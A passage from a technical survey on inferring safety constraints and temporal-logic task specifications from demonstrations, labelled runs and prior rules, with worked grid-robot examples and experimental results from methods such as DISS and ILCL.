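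The bracketed term is the KL divergence between the expert's success rate and the random agent's. With five demonstrations, a candidate that all five satisfy and that random actions satisfy 20% of the time scores 8.0 nats. A candidate that only four satisfy, but that random actions satisfy 1% of the time, scores 15.9 nats. The learner would choose the second candidate and treat the fifth run as a failed attempt. This makes the method robust to an expert's mistakes, but it can lead the learner to treat a lawful run as a mistake and adopt a rule that is too strict.

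Computing φ̃ is the slowest step, but the learner can skip it for most candidates. If two candidates accept the same demonstrations and one is stricter, the stricter one has a lower φ̃ and therefore a higher score. The algorithm orders the candidates by implication, searches from "false" towards "true", and computes φ̃ only when a candidate accepts more demonstrations than each of its immediate predecessors.

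In the experiment, the robot already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and a person gave five demonstrations to convey the rest. The search covered 930 short formulas, had to compute φ̃ for 172 of them, and took about 95 seconds. It returned "if the robot is on a charger and has ever been on water, it has not been on water since it last crossed a mat", which is the drying rule stated in terms of the past. The score has no penalty for length, so the limit to 930 short formulas served as one.

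### Templates instead of a planner

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) extended their 2018 method, which needs no model of the environment. They assume that a task's formula combines three kinds of clause: conditions that always hold, subtasks that the expert eventually completes, and orderings between subtasks. They define a prior distribution over such formulas and use a sampling algorithm to draw 10,000 candidates roughly in proportion to their probability given the data.

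Without a planner, Shah and colleagues have to guess how surprising a demonstration is, so they treat all 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses in an N-clause formula as equally likely. Each added clause that a demonstration satisfies therefore doubles the likelihood. In the earlier calculation, this amounts to assuming that a free expert would break each clause half the time (p = 0.5), even a clause that nobody has any reason to break. When they dropped this bonus and scored formulas only on whether the demonstrations satisfied them, they tended to get simple, uninformative formulas.

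They tested the method on people setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces. The true task had one safety rule, that the person's wrists must stay away from the centrepiece, and required the large plate, small plate and bowl to be placed in that order. With one prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With another prior, which favoured long sequences, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also wrongly required the fork to be placed before the spoon, an order that only four demonstrations broke.

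The templates separate safety conditions from goals by construction. They cannot express the water rule because the condition that activates an ordering is fixed before the run starts, while the robot can get wet at any time and more than once.

### Planning for an agent that reacts to the wind

The 2017 score assumes the expert picks the whole run at once. Vazquez-Chanlatte's 2022 dissertation, *Specifications from Demonstrations*, brings this line of work together and describes the 2017 model as a special case for deterministic or nearly deterministic environments. To handle wind, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used maximum causal entropy in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019). They compute the policy with the same kind of backward calculation that McPherson and colleagues later used, except that the only reward comes at the end of the run.

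That reward depends on the whole history. If the learner does not know in advance what the robot has to remember, the obvious approach is to build a tree of every possible run. With four actions and two possible wind outcomes per step, a ten-step tree has about a billion leaves. Most of the tree is redundant, however, and a binary decision diagram compresses it in two ways:

- It merges branches whose futures are identical. Two histories that leave the robot dry, on the same cell and at the same step lead to the same continuation.
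- It skips choices that cannot affect the outcome, such as every move after the robot has touched lava. The smooth maximum of |A| equal values α is α + ln|A|, so skipping n choices simply adds n ln|A| to the value.

The diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the run, which turns an exponential computation into a polynomial one. For the full robot task over ten steps, the diagram had 577 nodes, while storing the product process step by step would have taken 2,560 entries for each automaton state.

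Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia then compared candidates on six unlabelled demonstrations. In one, the robot failed because the wind kept pushing it and it could not dry off in time. The table gives the log-likelihood of the demonstrations in nats, relative to random actions.

| Candidate task | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Never lava | −22 |
| Never charge while wet | −10 |
| Never lava, never charge while wet | −2 |
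| Reach a charger | 5 |
| Reach a charger, never lava | 4 |
| Reach a charger, never charge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task ranked first despite the failed run. Safety rules are hard to learn in isolation with this model because, as the table shows, each one alone explains the demonstrations worse than random actions do. This is presumably because an agent that cared only about avoiding lava would stay well away from it and otherwise wander. When the goal is included, the two safety rules together add 22 nats.

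The order in which a search adds requirements matters too. Adding "never lava" to "reach a charger" lowers the score slightly, but adding it after the drying rule raises the score by 12. A search that tries requirements one at a time might reject the lava rule early, so it needs to try that rule again later.

### Demonstration Informed Specification Search

The 2019 method can score any candidate, but it leaves open which candidates to try. Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the demonstrations themselves to choose. It turns the problem into a series of standard ones, each of which asks for a small DFA that fits some labelled runs. The labels are the algorithm's own guesses. One iteration goes as follows:

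1. Sample a small DFA that agrees with the current list of labelled runs, which starts empty. In their implementation, a SAT solver lists the 20 smallest such DFAs and the algorithm picks one at random, favouring the smaller ones.
2. Compute the maximum-causal-entropy policy for this DFA, and from it the energy.
3. For each step of the demonstrations, work out how the surprise would change if the routes that leave the demonstration at that step became slightly more valuable. This slope is positive where a tempting alternative makes the expert's choice look odd.
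4. Pick a step, favouring steep slopes, and use the policy to sample a run that leaves the demonstration there. If the slope is positive, pick a run that the DFA accepts and label it a violation. If it is negative, pick a run that the DFA rejects and label it a success.
5. Add the label to the list, overriding any older label that conflicts with it, and return to step 1.

The slope in step 3 depends only on probabilities that the planner already provides. Suppose the robot turned towards a mat at a point where the policy gives a 70% chance of taking a shortcut to the charger instead. This step contributes 0.7 to the slope. The shortcut also made the previous move more likely, so labelling the shortcut a violation would make that move more surprising. If the policy gave the previous move a probability of 0.9, its contribution is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.07. The total is 0.63, so labelling the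 shortcut a violation should make the demonstration less surprising overall.

A guessed label can be wrong, so the algorithm must be able to undo it. It uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. A candidate with lower energy always replaces the current one, and a candidate whose energy is higher by ΔU replaces it with probability e^(−ΔU/T). The temperature T falls from 101 to 1 over 100 iterations, so the chance of accepting a candidate that is 5 nats worse falls from 95% to less than 1%. Every ten iterations, the search restarts from one of the best candidates so far.

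### The drying rule from one recording

In one recording on the robot's grid, the robot tries to move left, but the wind pushes it down into the water. It walks to a mat and then heads down, and the recording stops before it reaches a charger. *L*LM*, which later used DISS as a component, points out that a demonstration need not satisfy the task it demonstrates. The robot may slip, or the recording may end early.

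Suppose the current candidate is "never lava, and eventually reach a charger". An agent pursuing it would often go straight from the water to the charger. The recorded robot heads for the mat instead, and the steepest slope in the recording is at that point. The algorithm samples the direct route, whose label sequence is "w c", and marks it as a violation, although the candidate accepts it. The recorded run, completed by a walk to the charger, has the sequence "w d c" and counts as a success. One of the smallest DFAs that fits both examples and the known goal is the true task.

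This label is a guess that a later iteration can overturn, whereas the counterexamples that Chou and colleagues generate stay on the list permanently. DISS therefore tolerates less skilled experts and random environments.

### What the experiments found

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran DISS on the eight-by-eight grid with a planning horizon of 15 steps and θ = 1. In both experiments they dropped plain floor from the labelled runs and collapsed repeated labels into one, which steered the search away from automata that count steps.

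In the incremental experiment, DISS received the single unfinished recording and the information that the task included reaching a charger and avoiding lava. It found a probable DFA in fewer than six iterations. In the other experiment, it searched over all DFAs on the labels without that information. It received two complete, unlabelled demonstrations, one that went straight to the charger and one that passed through water and a mat. The energy dropped sharply at about 15 iterations, when the search found that touching lava is permanent.

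Two simpler searches served as baselines for DISS. One listed DFAs from the smallest upwards, and the other was DISS with the step in the demonstration chosen at random instead of by slope. DISS reached lower energies in far fewer iterations than either. The gap in running time was smaller. Without prior knowledge, DISS took 542 seconds, enumeration 617 and the random version 764. With prior knowledge, the times were 353, 820 and 464. Planning took most of the time, and enumeration had to plan for many more distinct DFAs. These results come from one grid with one or two demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how the search would perform with more labels or a longer horizon.

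In both experiments, the learned DFAs required the robot to cross a mat between water and the charger. They differed from the true DFA mainly in which runs they accepted after the robot had reached the charger. Within 15 steps on this grid, a run effectively ends when the robot first reaches the charger, so several DFAs had the same energy and the data did not favor the correct one. These differences matter for a robot that keeps working after it recharges.

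DISS also has trouble with redundant actions. If two actions do the same thing, DISS treats using the one the expert did not use as leaving the demonstration. It may then label a run as a violation even though the run is equivalent to a successful demonstration. The proposed remedy is to start by treating all actions at a step as equivalent and to separate two of them only when some candidate gives them different values.

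### Several small automata instead of one

The true task has separate requirements, but a single DFA tracks them all at once, which makes them hard to tell apart. In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) instead learn a set of DFAs, and a run satisfies the set if every DFA accepts it. Their SAT encoding requires all the DFAs to accept each positive example and at least one to reject each negative example.

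Sets of several DFAs cannot always be ranked by size. For example, a pair with three states each is neither smaller nor larger than a pair with two and four states. The algorithm therefore returns a solution for every combination of sizes that no other solution improves on. In one test with two independent ordering requirements, a single DFA needed nine states.

They then put this learner inside DISS and repeated the grid experiment. This produced a set of DFAs that captured the task exactly, whereas the single DFA from 2021 had allowed an order of visits that the task forbids. Both versions needed a similar number of guessed labels (fewer than 60) and took a similar amount of time.

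A calculation with their description-length formula suggests why. The formula charges mostly for transitions that change the state. With four labels, it gives these lengths for the robot's task:

| Description of the task | States | Transitions that change the state | Length in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DFA, correct | 5 | 11 | 64.5 |
| One DFA that accepts anything after the first lawful charge | 4 | 6 | 36.3 |
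| Three DFAs, correct | 2, 2 and 3 | 5 | 34.3 |

The correct single DFA must track whether the robot is wet and whether it has charged, with a separate transition to the violation state from each combination. A DFA that stops tracking anything after the first charge has a description 28 nats shorter. If the demonstrations end at that charge, this shortcut adds no surprise, so the wrong automaton has lower energy. When the learner may use three DFAs, the correct description is shorter than either single-DFA description.

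This is an inductive bias, a preference built into the learner for choosing among candidates that fit the data equally well. It helps when the true rule is a conjunction of small requirements, which is how people tend to write safety rules. It doesn't help when the requirements depend on each other, for example if the robot may charge while wet, but only on its second visit.

### Separating the safety rule from the goal

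A CMDP needs a safety automaton whose violations carry a cost, but these methods return a description of the whole task. The simplest way to get the safety rule alone is to fix the goal in advance. In 2017, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues joined every candidate to the known requirement to recharge without touching lava, and the incremental DISS experiment did the same. The search then adds a new requirement, but not necessarily a safety rule. For example, the 2017 candidates included "the robot crosses a mat at some point", which is another goal. A learner could rule these out by considering only safety automata, each joined to the known goal for scoring. The negative log-likelihoods from 2019 show that scoring them without the goal would fail.

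Watanabe and colleagues instead take the safety rule as given and learn the goal. They enforce the rule throughout state merging rather than applying it to the finished automaton.

When the goal is unknown, decomposing the task into several DFAs makes it easy to see which parts are safety rules and which are goals. In the three-part version of the robot's task, the lava DFA and the water DFA each reject only in a state that no run can leave, so they are already safety automata. The charger DFA starts in a rejecting state and leaves it when the robot charges, so it describes a goal and should not carry a cost.

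For a single DFA, there is a mechanical construction:

1. Find every state from which no sequence of labels leads to an accepting state.
2. Merge these states into one, Violated.
3. Make all the other states accepting, and merge any that have become equivalent.

The new automaton rejects a run as soon as the task becomes impossible to complete. Applied to the correct five-state DFA, the construction leaves one violation state and four others. Those four merge into two, Dry and Wet, because it no longer matters whether the robot has already charged. The result is the three-state safety automaton of the running example.

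However, errors in the task carry over to the safety rule. The same construction, applied to the four-state DFA that accepts anything after the first lawful charge, gives a safety rule that stops applying when the robot first recharges. After that, the robot may enter lava or charge while wet without violating the rule.

Deadlines cause the opposite error. The 2019 task required the robot to reach a charger within ten steps. If it misses that deadline, no continuation of the run can satisfy the task, so the construction counts lateness alone as a safety violation. An engineer who wants only the lava and water rules has to remove the deadline before extracting them.

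## How can a rule be learned together with the policy that must obey it?

The searches for whole tasks use a planner to compute how an agent pursuing each candidate would behave. Planning takes seconds or minutes on a small grid with known probabilities. For a walking robot or an arm, the learner usually has to train a policy by trial and error instead, which is slow, so it can try only a few candidates. The methods below use each trained policy to help choose the next candidate. Like greedy constraint inference, most of them assume the learner knows the expert's reward.

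### A game between constraints and policies

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game between two parts of the learning algorithm, which take turns. The policy player trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The constraint player then picks the constraint that best separates the policies trained so far from the expert.

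Suppose the robot's demonstrations have the label sequences "c" and "w d c", and the constraint player chooses among rules over labels. The game could go like this:

1. With no rule, the best policy wades through the water and charges at once.
2. The constraint player needs a rule that this run breaks and the demonstrations keep. It proposes "never step straight from water onto a charger".
3. The policy player finds a loophole: it takes one step on plain floor between the water and the charger.
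4. The constraint player now needs a rule that both runs break. The drying rule is one.
5. The best policy under the drying rule crosses the mat, as the expert does, so no rule that the expert keeps can reject its runs.

This resembles the search for cheaper counterexamples that Chou, Ozay and Berenson ran in 2020, with a trained policy in place of their planner.

In the version by Kim and colleagues, the constraint is a cost on the current state and action. Write J(π, k) for the expected total cost of policy π under cost k, and π_E for the expert's policy. In round i, the policy player solves

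$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, k_i) \le J(\pi_E, k_i),$$

and the constraint player then chooses

$$k_{i+1} = \arg\max_k \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j \le i} \big[J(\pi_j, k) - J(\pi_E, k)\big] - \Omega(k).$$

T is the length of a run, and Ω is a regulariser, a term that keeps the choice from changing sharply between rounds. The budget in each round is the expert's cost, so nobody has to guess it.

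Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the proposed constraints yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint. The reward guarantee holds because the expert meets its own budget, so the best policy within that budget earns at least as much. The safety guarantee requires the constraint player to use a no-regret method, meaning that over many rounds it does almost as well as if it had always made the single best choice. Each policy violates the constraint it trained on no more than the expert does. If the policies kept violating the true constraint much more than the expert, the constraint player would have done much better by proposing the true constraint every round, which a no-regret method rules out. The proof needs the true constraint to be among the candidates, but it does not need the expert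 to be optimal.

The guarantee covers the policy, so the learned constraint can still differ from the true one. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal, because it requires knowing the constraint even in places the agent has no reason to visit. Their view is reasonable if only the policy will be used, but not if someone wants to read the rule or reuse it on another grid.

In their simplest experiments, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for moving in one direction and had to obey either a speed limit or a ban on crossing a diagonal line. The learned limits converged to the true ones when the candidate constraints were linear functions of the relevant variables. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned constraint no longer matched the true one exactly, but the policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

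### Why one task gives a rule that is too strict

Reinforcement learning often adds a bonus for random behaviour, which gives the policy some chance of visiting any state it can reach. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, just as maximum likelihood favours the strictest rule.

Learning from several tasks can correct restrictive and permissive errors in the rule at once. Suppose a second expert, under the same rule, has to reach a charger on the far side of the water, and it wades across and dries itself. A learned ban on water would conflict with this demonstration. In the second task, the policy player also gains from shortcuts that were useless in the first, such as charging while wet, so it commits violations that the first task would never produce.

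In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had already applied their sampling of better runs to constraints shared across tasks, using an integer program to find the forbidden region. Kim and colleagues object that this needs special solvers for each type of constraint and uniform sampling over all the better runs, which is difficult in high dimensions. Their multi-task game needs only ordinary reinforcement learning. It trains one policy per task, all under a single constraint that every task's expert must satisfy.

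They tested it on ten navigation tasks in one maze. The simulated robot could pass through walls but incurred a cost of 1 for each step inside one, and the learner did not know where the walls were. The policies matched the experts' reward and safety within one round, and over further rounds the learned constraint came close to the true layout. A network trained on a single task predicted false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs, by averaging or by taking the maximum, did not work either. Taking the maximum keeps every false wall that any network predicts, whereas in the joint game a false wall has to be consistent with the paths of all ten experts.

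The number of tasks needed depends on the goal. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, identifying a cost on states and actions exactly requires as many independent experts as there are state–action pairs, each limited by the constraint. The robot's grid would require 256 experts, or 768 if the cost also depends on the automaton's state. To do well on average over new tasks drawn from the same source, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the square of the run length.

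### Readable rules without memory

The constraint in the maze was a neural network, so the researchers had to query it cell by cell to see what it had learned. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) at Ghent University instead look for constraints in the form of a logic program, which they argue is easier to interpret and to carry over to similar environments.

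In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens effectively play one round of the game. They train a policy with no constraint and a second network that learns which states the expert tends to visit. They use the states that the unconstrained policy visits, but the expert probably would not, as negative examples, and a third network turns these into a logical rule. In a test where an agent had to cross an open area with a forbidden part, the method returned "x < 10.9 and y > 7.6". The overlap between this region and the true one was 0.86 of their combined area. When 10%, 20% and 30% of the demonstrators ignored the constraint, the overlap fell to 0.81, 0.67 and 0.40. With only one round, the method would miss a loophole that becomes attractive only after the first ban is in place.

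Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, work in the opposite direction. They fit boxes around the expert's data, forbid everything outside them, and train a policy with a cost of 1 for each violation. They then drop every clause that the policy rarely violated while learning to maximize reward. In their small example, this reduces six clauses to one, which describes a single forbidden area. They argue that the union of the boxes is convex, which would support a safety guarantee. But a union of boxes is generally not convex, and the two boxes in their example form an L shape, which is not.

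The method came close to the expert's reward and cost on the tasks it learned from, but the rules also encoded features of those tasks. In one task a simulated robot drove to a goal, and in the other it pushed a box there, with the same kind of hazards to avoid. The pushing robot's true cost was 54.5 under rules learned from driving, compared with 26.2 under rules learned from pushing. The driving robot's cost fell from 27.9 to 4.5 under rules learned from pushing, but its reward also fell, from 13.9 to 0.5. Kim and colleagues try to solve this problem by using several tasks at once.

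*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) also learns rules and a policy together. At each iteration it turns the newly inferred rules into penalties on the agent's reward, and later rules can make exceptions to earlier ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) uses weighted constraints to handle social norms that may conflict. Weights suit norms that can give way to each other, but a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. Yue and colleagues found this weakness when they moved penalties to new environments.

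Rules about only the current state and action, such as those from the decision trees, cannot express "no charging until dry". According to Cho and colleagues, earlier logic learners mostly produce statements that hold throughout a run, such as "x is always below 3", or statements about particular time steps. Their method, Inverse Logic-Constraint Learning (ILCL), published in a robotics journal in January 2026, uses the game of Kim and colleagues with temporal-logic formulas as the constraints.

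### Breeding formulas

ILCL represents a formula as a tree. Its leaves are comparisons such as "distance to red > θ", where θ is a threshold still to be found, and its inner nodes are logical and temporal operators. Besides always, eventually, next and until, the language has release, written **R**. The formula φ **R** ψ means that ψ must hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or for good if φ never does. Since no cell on the robot's grid is both a mat and a charger, the drying rule is a tree with six nodes:

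$$\mathbf{G}\big(\neg w \vee (d \;\mathbf{R}\; \neg c)\big).$$

The constraint player searches for trees with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best:

1. Build short formulas in five shapes, one for each temporal operator. With κ state variables there are 6κ + 8κ² of them, which makes 860 for a task with ten variables and 4,004 for one with 22, so the algorithm uses only a subset of the variables. Add random trees grown from these short ones.
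2. For each tree, find the thresholds that give the highest score, using a randomised search.
3. Select the highest-scoring trees as parents, after subtracting a penalty for size.
4. Create offspring. Crossover swaps randomly chosen branches between two trees. One kind of mutation replaces a node or deletes it with everything below it, and another inserts a new operator above a node.
5. Repeat until some formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every run of the earlier policies, or until the step limit (four or five in the experiments).

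The score, or fitness, is

$$\text{fitness}(\varphi) = (\text{share of earlier policies' runs that break } \varphi) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every demonstration satisfies } \varphi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A formula scores 0.6 if 600 out of 1,000 runs break it, but 0 if even one demonstration breaks it. The true rule therefore cannot be selected if the expert breaks it once. The likelihood scores from 2017 and 2019 could treat such a demonstration as a failed attempt.

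The size penalty is proportional to (n − 2)², where n is the number of nodes. This factor is 16 for the drying rule, which has six nodes, and 9 for "never step straight from water onto a charger", which has five. The simpler rule is therefore chosen until the policy player finds the loophole.

The fitness counts every run of the earlier policies, including runs that obey the true rule. The constraint player therefore still gains by rejecting an obedient policy's runs if it can do so without rejecting a demonstration, and this pushes later candidates towards restrictive errors. The proof by Kim and colleagues does not settle whether the game converges here, because it assumes that a blend of two candidates is also a candidate, which is not true of formulas. ILCL therefore compares the policies from all rounds, instead of simply returning its last formula, and returns the formula whose policy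 acts most like the expert in the states the expert visited.

### Training a policy under a formula

The policy player trains in the product process of each formula's DFA. A signal that indicates only whether a finished run broke the formula is hard to learn from, so Cho and colleagues change the signal in two ways.

They first make the cost depend on how badly the run broke the formula. Temporal-logic formulas over numbers have a robustness ρ(ξ), which is positive if run ξ satisfies the formula and negative if it breaks it, and which grows with the margin. For "always stay more than 0.2 from red", it is the smallest distance to red during the run, minus 0.2. The cost of a run is

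$$C(\xi) = \alpha\,[\xi \text{ breaks } \varphi] + \frac{1-\alpha}{\Upsilon}\,\min\big(\max(-\rho(\xi),\,0),\;\Upsilon\big),$$

where the bracket is 1 or 0, α sets the balance between the two terms, and Υ caps the effect of large violations. With α = 0.5 and Υ = 0.1, a run that comes within 0.15 of red has robustness −0.05 and costs 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

They then spread this cost over the run. Each step receives the average cost of all stored runs that contain the same cell, automaton state and action. Suppose a run has a cost of 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. If 100 stored runs share an opening move and ten of them break the rule, that move gets a cost of 0.1. Stepping onto a charger while wet gets a cost of 1, because every run that contains this step breaks the rule. The agent now gets a signal at every step, but harmless moves also receive some of the cost. The total cost of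 a run also no longer equals the probability of a violation, as it did when the only cost came on entering Violated.

The policy then maximises reward minus a multiplier λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds a limit, and training adjusts λ as other constrained methods do. The limit is εα/N, where N is the number of runs sampled from the current policy and ε is less than 1. A run that breaks the formula has a cost of at least α, so a single violation among N runs raises their average cost to at least α/N, which exceeds the limit. The limit can therefore be met only if no sampled run breaks the formula, although the multiplier enforces it only approximately.

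### How well it worked

The experiments covered three simulated environments and four true rules. The learner received 20 demonstrations for each navigation rule and 100 for each of the other tasks. The last column reports a check that is mostly unaffected by imperfect policy training. For one learned formula per task, Cho and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs that obeyed it and counted how many broke the true rule.

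| Task | True rule | What changed in the unseen environments | Runs that obeyed the learned formula but broke the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, avoiding regions | Never touch red, and avoid blue until reaching green | Larger space, different regions | 1.3% |
| Navigation, visiting regions | Visit red, green and blue in that order | Larger space, different regions | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | No contact before the start point, firm contact afterwards | Wavy surfaces | 0% |
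| Inserting a peg into a shallow hole | Once the peg is tilted, keep it against the hole, and against the gripper's jaw until it is in | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° instead of at most 10° | 11.2% |

Three of the baselines, including the method of Kim and colleagues, learn a cost on the current state and action. The other two are inverse reinforcement learning methods that divide a task into stages. In the training environments, ILCL broke the true rule least often on every task. Its violation rate was still as high as 32.5% on the task of avoiding regions, which Cho and colleagues report is 50.4% lower than the best baseline's rate.

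In the unseen environments, ILCL again had the lowest violation rates. Every baseline broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for a stage-based method on wiping, which had a modest rate but often got stuck at the start and never did the task. The comparison is weak evidence of how good the search is, because the three constraint baselines could not have represented these rules however long they trained.

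On the unseen peg task, ILCL's own policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs. Most of these violations were slight, and a single bad step marks a whole run as a violation. Cho and colleagues also attribute the violations partly to the multiplier, which lets the policy trade some safety for reward in new settings. The check with obedient runs supports their explanation, since the rate for the peg formula was only 11.2%. The average across the four tasks, with one formula each, was 7.8% (± 8.7% between tasks), with 86% of the expert's reward. In a test on a real arm, the learned constraint also worked for holes tilted by −25°, 60° and 90°, after four hours of further policy training for each.

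### Formulas that look alike

The learned formulas are close to the true ones on paper, but some of them differ in meaning. For the task of avoiding regions, the true and learned rules are

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg red \wedge (\neg blue \;\mathbf{U}\; green) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\mathbf{G}\,\neg red \wedge \neg blue)\;\mathbf{U}\; green.$$

The learned formula differs from the original only in the position of one bracket and in slightly different distances, for example 0.205 from red instead of 0.2. In the learned formula, the ban on red is inside the "until", so it applies only if there is some step before the robot reaches green. A robot that starts anywhere other than green must satisfy "never red" on its first step, which binds it for the whole run. A robot that starts on green has already met the "until" condition and may then drive over red. If red were lava and green were a mat, a robot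 that started on the mat would have no rule against driving over lava.

The rule for visiting regions is a goal, not a safety rule, but it has the same kind of gap. The true formula is "eventually red, and after that eventually green, and after that eventually blue". The learned one is

$$\big((\mathbf{F}\; blue)\;\mathbf{U}\; green\big)\;\mathbf{U}\; red.$$

A run that starts on red satisfies this at once and need not visit anything else. For most runs that start elsewhere, it also forces the order red, green, blue. The learned distances are within 0.001 of the true ones. The runs that broke the true rule missed it by about 0.19 on average, which suggests that those robots skipped whole regions rather than stopping just short of an edge.

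The wiping formulas look less alike because the "until" and the "release" are swapped, yet the learned formula produced no violations. It would let the robot touch the surface at the start point, lift off, move away and come back to begin wiping, which the true rule forbids. The reward gives the robot no reason to do this, so the difference did not show up in the tests, but it could under another reward.

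In the peg task, the learned formula is more permissive than the true rule only in its thresholds. It requires the peg to stay within 0.0055 of the jaw instead of 0.0053, and to tilt by at least 34.68° instead of 34.88°. Its other differences make it stricter. Even so, 11.2% of the runs that obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule, probably because maximising reward gives a policy no incentive to stay further inside a limit than it must.

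## What do labelled violations, queries and prior rules add?

Most of the methods so far infer what a rule forbids from runs that obey it, by looking for higher-reward runs that the expert passed up. A person or program that can recognise violations can supply this evidence directly, by labelling runs, writing down part of the rule or answering the learner's questions. The learner then doesn't need to know the reward, and nobody has to demonstrate the task well.

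### Learning from marked runs

A safe label gives the learner more information than a violation label, because it means that every prefix of the run is safe too. A violation label means that some step broke the rule, but doesn't identify which one. Suppose the run "water, floor, charger, mat" is labelled a violation. From this label alone, the rule might forbid the robot to touch water at all. If another run that begins with "water, floor" is labelled safe, the breach must have come at the charger or the mat.

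De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, learn a restraining bolt from an expert's traces instead of writing it by hand. They then attach it to a learner whose states and actions differ from the expert's, which is possible because the bolt reads only labels. WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, a web page on the experiments, describes the procedure:

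1. Fix a formula.
2. Let an expert play an easy version of a game, record the label sequences, and use the formula to mark each one good or bad.
3. Learn a DFA from the marked traces.
4. Train a different agent on a harder version of the game, with the learned DFA as its bolt.
5. Check the trained agent against the original formula.

| Game | Expert | Learner | The only good trace | One of the bad traces |
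|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Fires at the bricks | Has to use the ball | Three columns of bricks, in order | The third column, then the second |
| Sapientino, an educational robot game | Steps in four directions | Turns and drives | Red, green, blue | Red, green, green |
| A Minecraft-like game | Jumps straight to a resource or tool | Turns and drives | Iron, wood, factory | Iron, wood, toolshed |

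The experimenters dropped steps without labels, which left one distinct good trace per game. They say the learned DFA is typically not the same as the formula but "close enough". They support this with recordings of the trained agents, but report no success rates and no measure of how much the DFA differs from the formula. One good trace is not enough to determine which variations are harmless, so whether the learned DFA accepts other traces depends on the bad examples and on the learner's bias toward small machines.

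The bad traces in all three games include the empty trace, because an agent that has done nothing has not reached the goal. A safety rule that forbids the empty trace forbids every trace. Anyone labelling runs for a safety automaton must therefore distinguish unfinished runs from runs that have already broken a rule.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, address the problem of finding the step at which a marked run went wrong. They argue that people can recognise an unsafe pattern more easily than they can demonstrate a good run. Their model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a run step by step and keeps a summary vector h of the run so far. At each step t it outputs a probability pₜ that the step is safe, and the probability that the whole run is safe is the product

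$$\Pr(\text{run is safe}) = \prod_t p_t .$$

Twenty step probabilities of 0.99 multiply to 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.01, the product drops below 0.01. To match a "violation" label, the network must give at least one step a low probability, and that step can't also occur after the same history in runs labelled safe. The policy receives h as an extra input, which serves the same purpose as the automaton state in the product process.

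Low and Kumar tested this on nine control tasks. In one rule, the agent could not spend more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. An automaton for that rule would need at least 969 states, one for each way that three steps outside the zone can fall within the last 19, so a neural network is a reasonable choice. For each task, they collected about 400,000 runs from an agent training without a constraint and labelled them with a script that applied the true rule. The network classified runs with 97% to 99% accuracy. On the simulated walking and driving tasks, policies trained with the network as the constraint reached the target of 90% compliant runs, judged by the true rule, and earned less reward than an unconstrained agent. Policies that could not see h did worse on three tasks.

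This approach needs a simulator because an agent that trains without constraints breaks the rule while it collects data. The learned rule is also not in a form that people can read.

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start from small sets of safe and unsafe runs and a formula with missing values, such as "always stay more than θ from lava". An optimiser proposes the values, a constrained learner trains a policy under the resulting formula, and a human expert labels the policy's runs, which are added to the data for the next round. They report that the learned values came close to the true ones and that the policies performed about as well as ones trained with the true constraint. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also learns the structure of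 the formula, using a genetic algorithm. In its experiments, a program stood in for the human and labelled the runs by checking them against the true constraint, so the labels contained no errors.

The expert's labels on the policy's own runs are better at correcting a rule that is too permissive than one that is too strict. If θ is too small, the policy goes too close to the lava and the expert marks those runs as violations. If θ is too large, the policy stays farther away than necessary and the expert marks every run as safe, so the labels don't reveal that the robot could have gone closer. Only a closer safe run from another source, such as the initial data, can show this.

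### A rule written in advance

A written rule labels infinitely many traces at once. Watanabe and colleagues use a known safety rule this way when they learn a task by merging states in a prefix tree. They pair each tree state with the state that the safety automaton reaches on the same prefix, and they merge two tree states only if both are paired with the same automaton state.

If the full water rule is written in advance for the earlier demonstrations "c" and "w d c", the start state has the partner Dry and the state after "w" has the partner Wet. The check therefore blocks the merge of these two states that would let a wet robot charge. The state after "w d" also has the partner Dry, so the check allows its useful merge with the start state.

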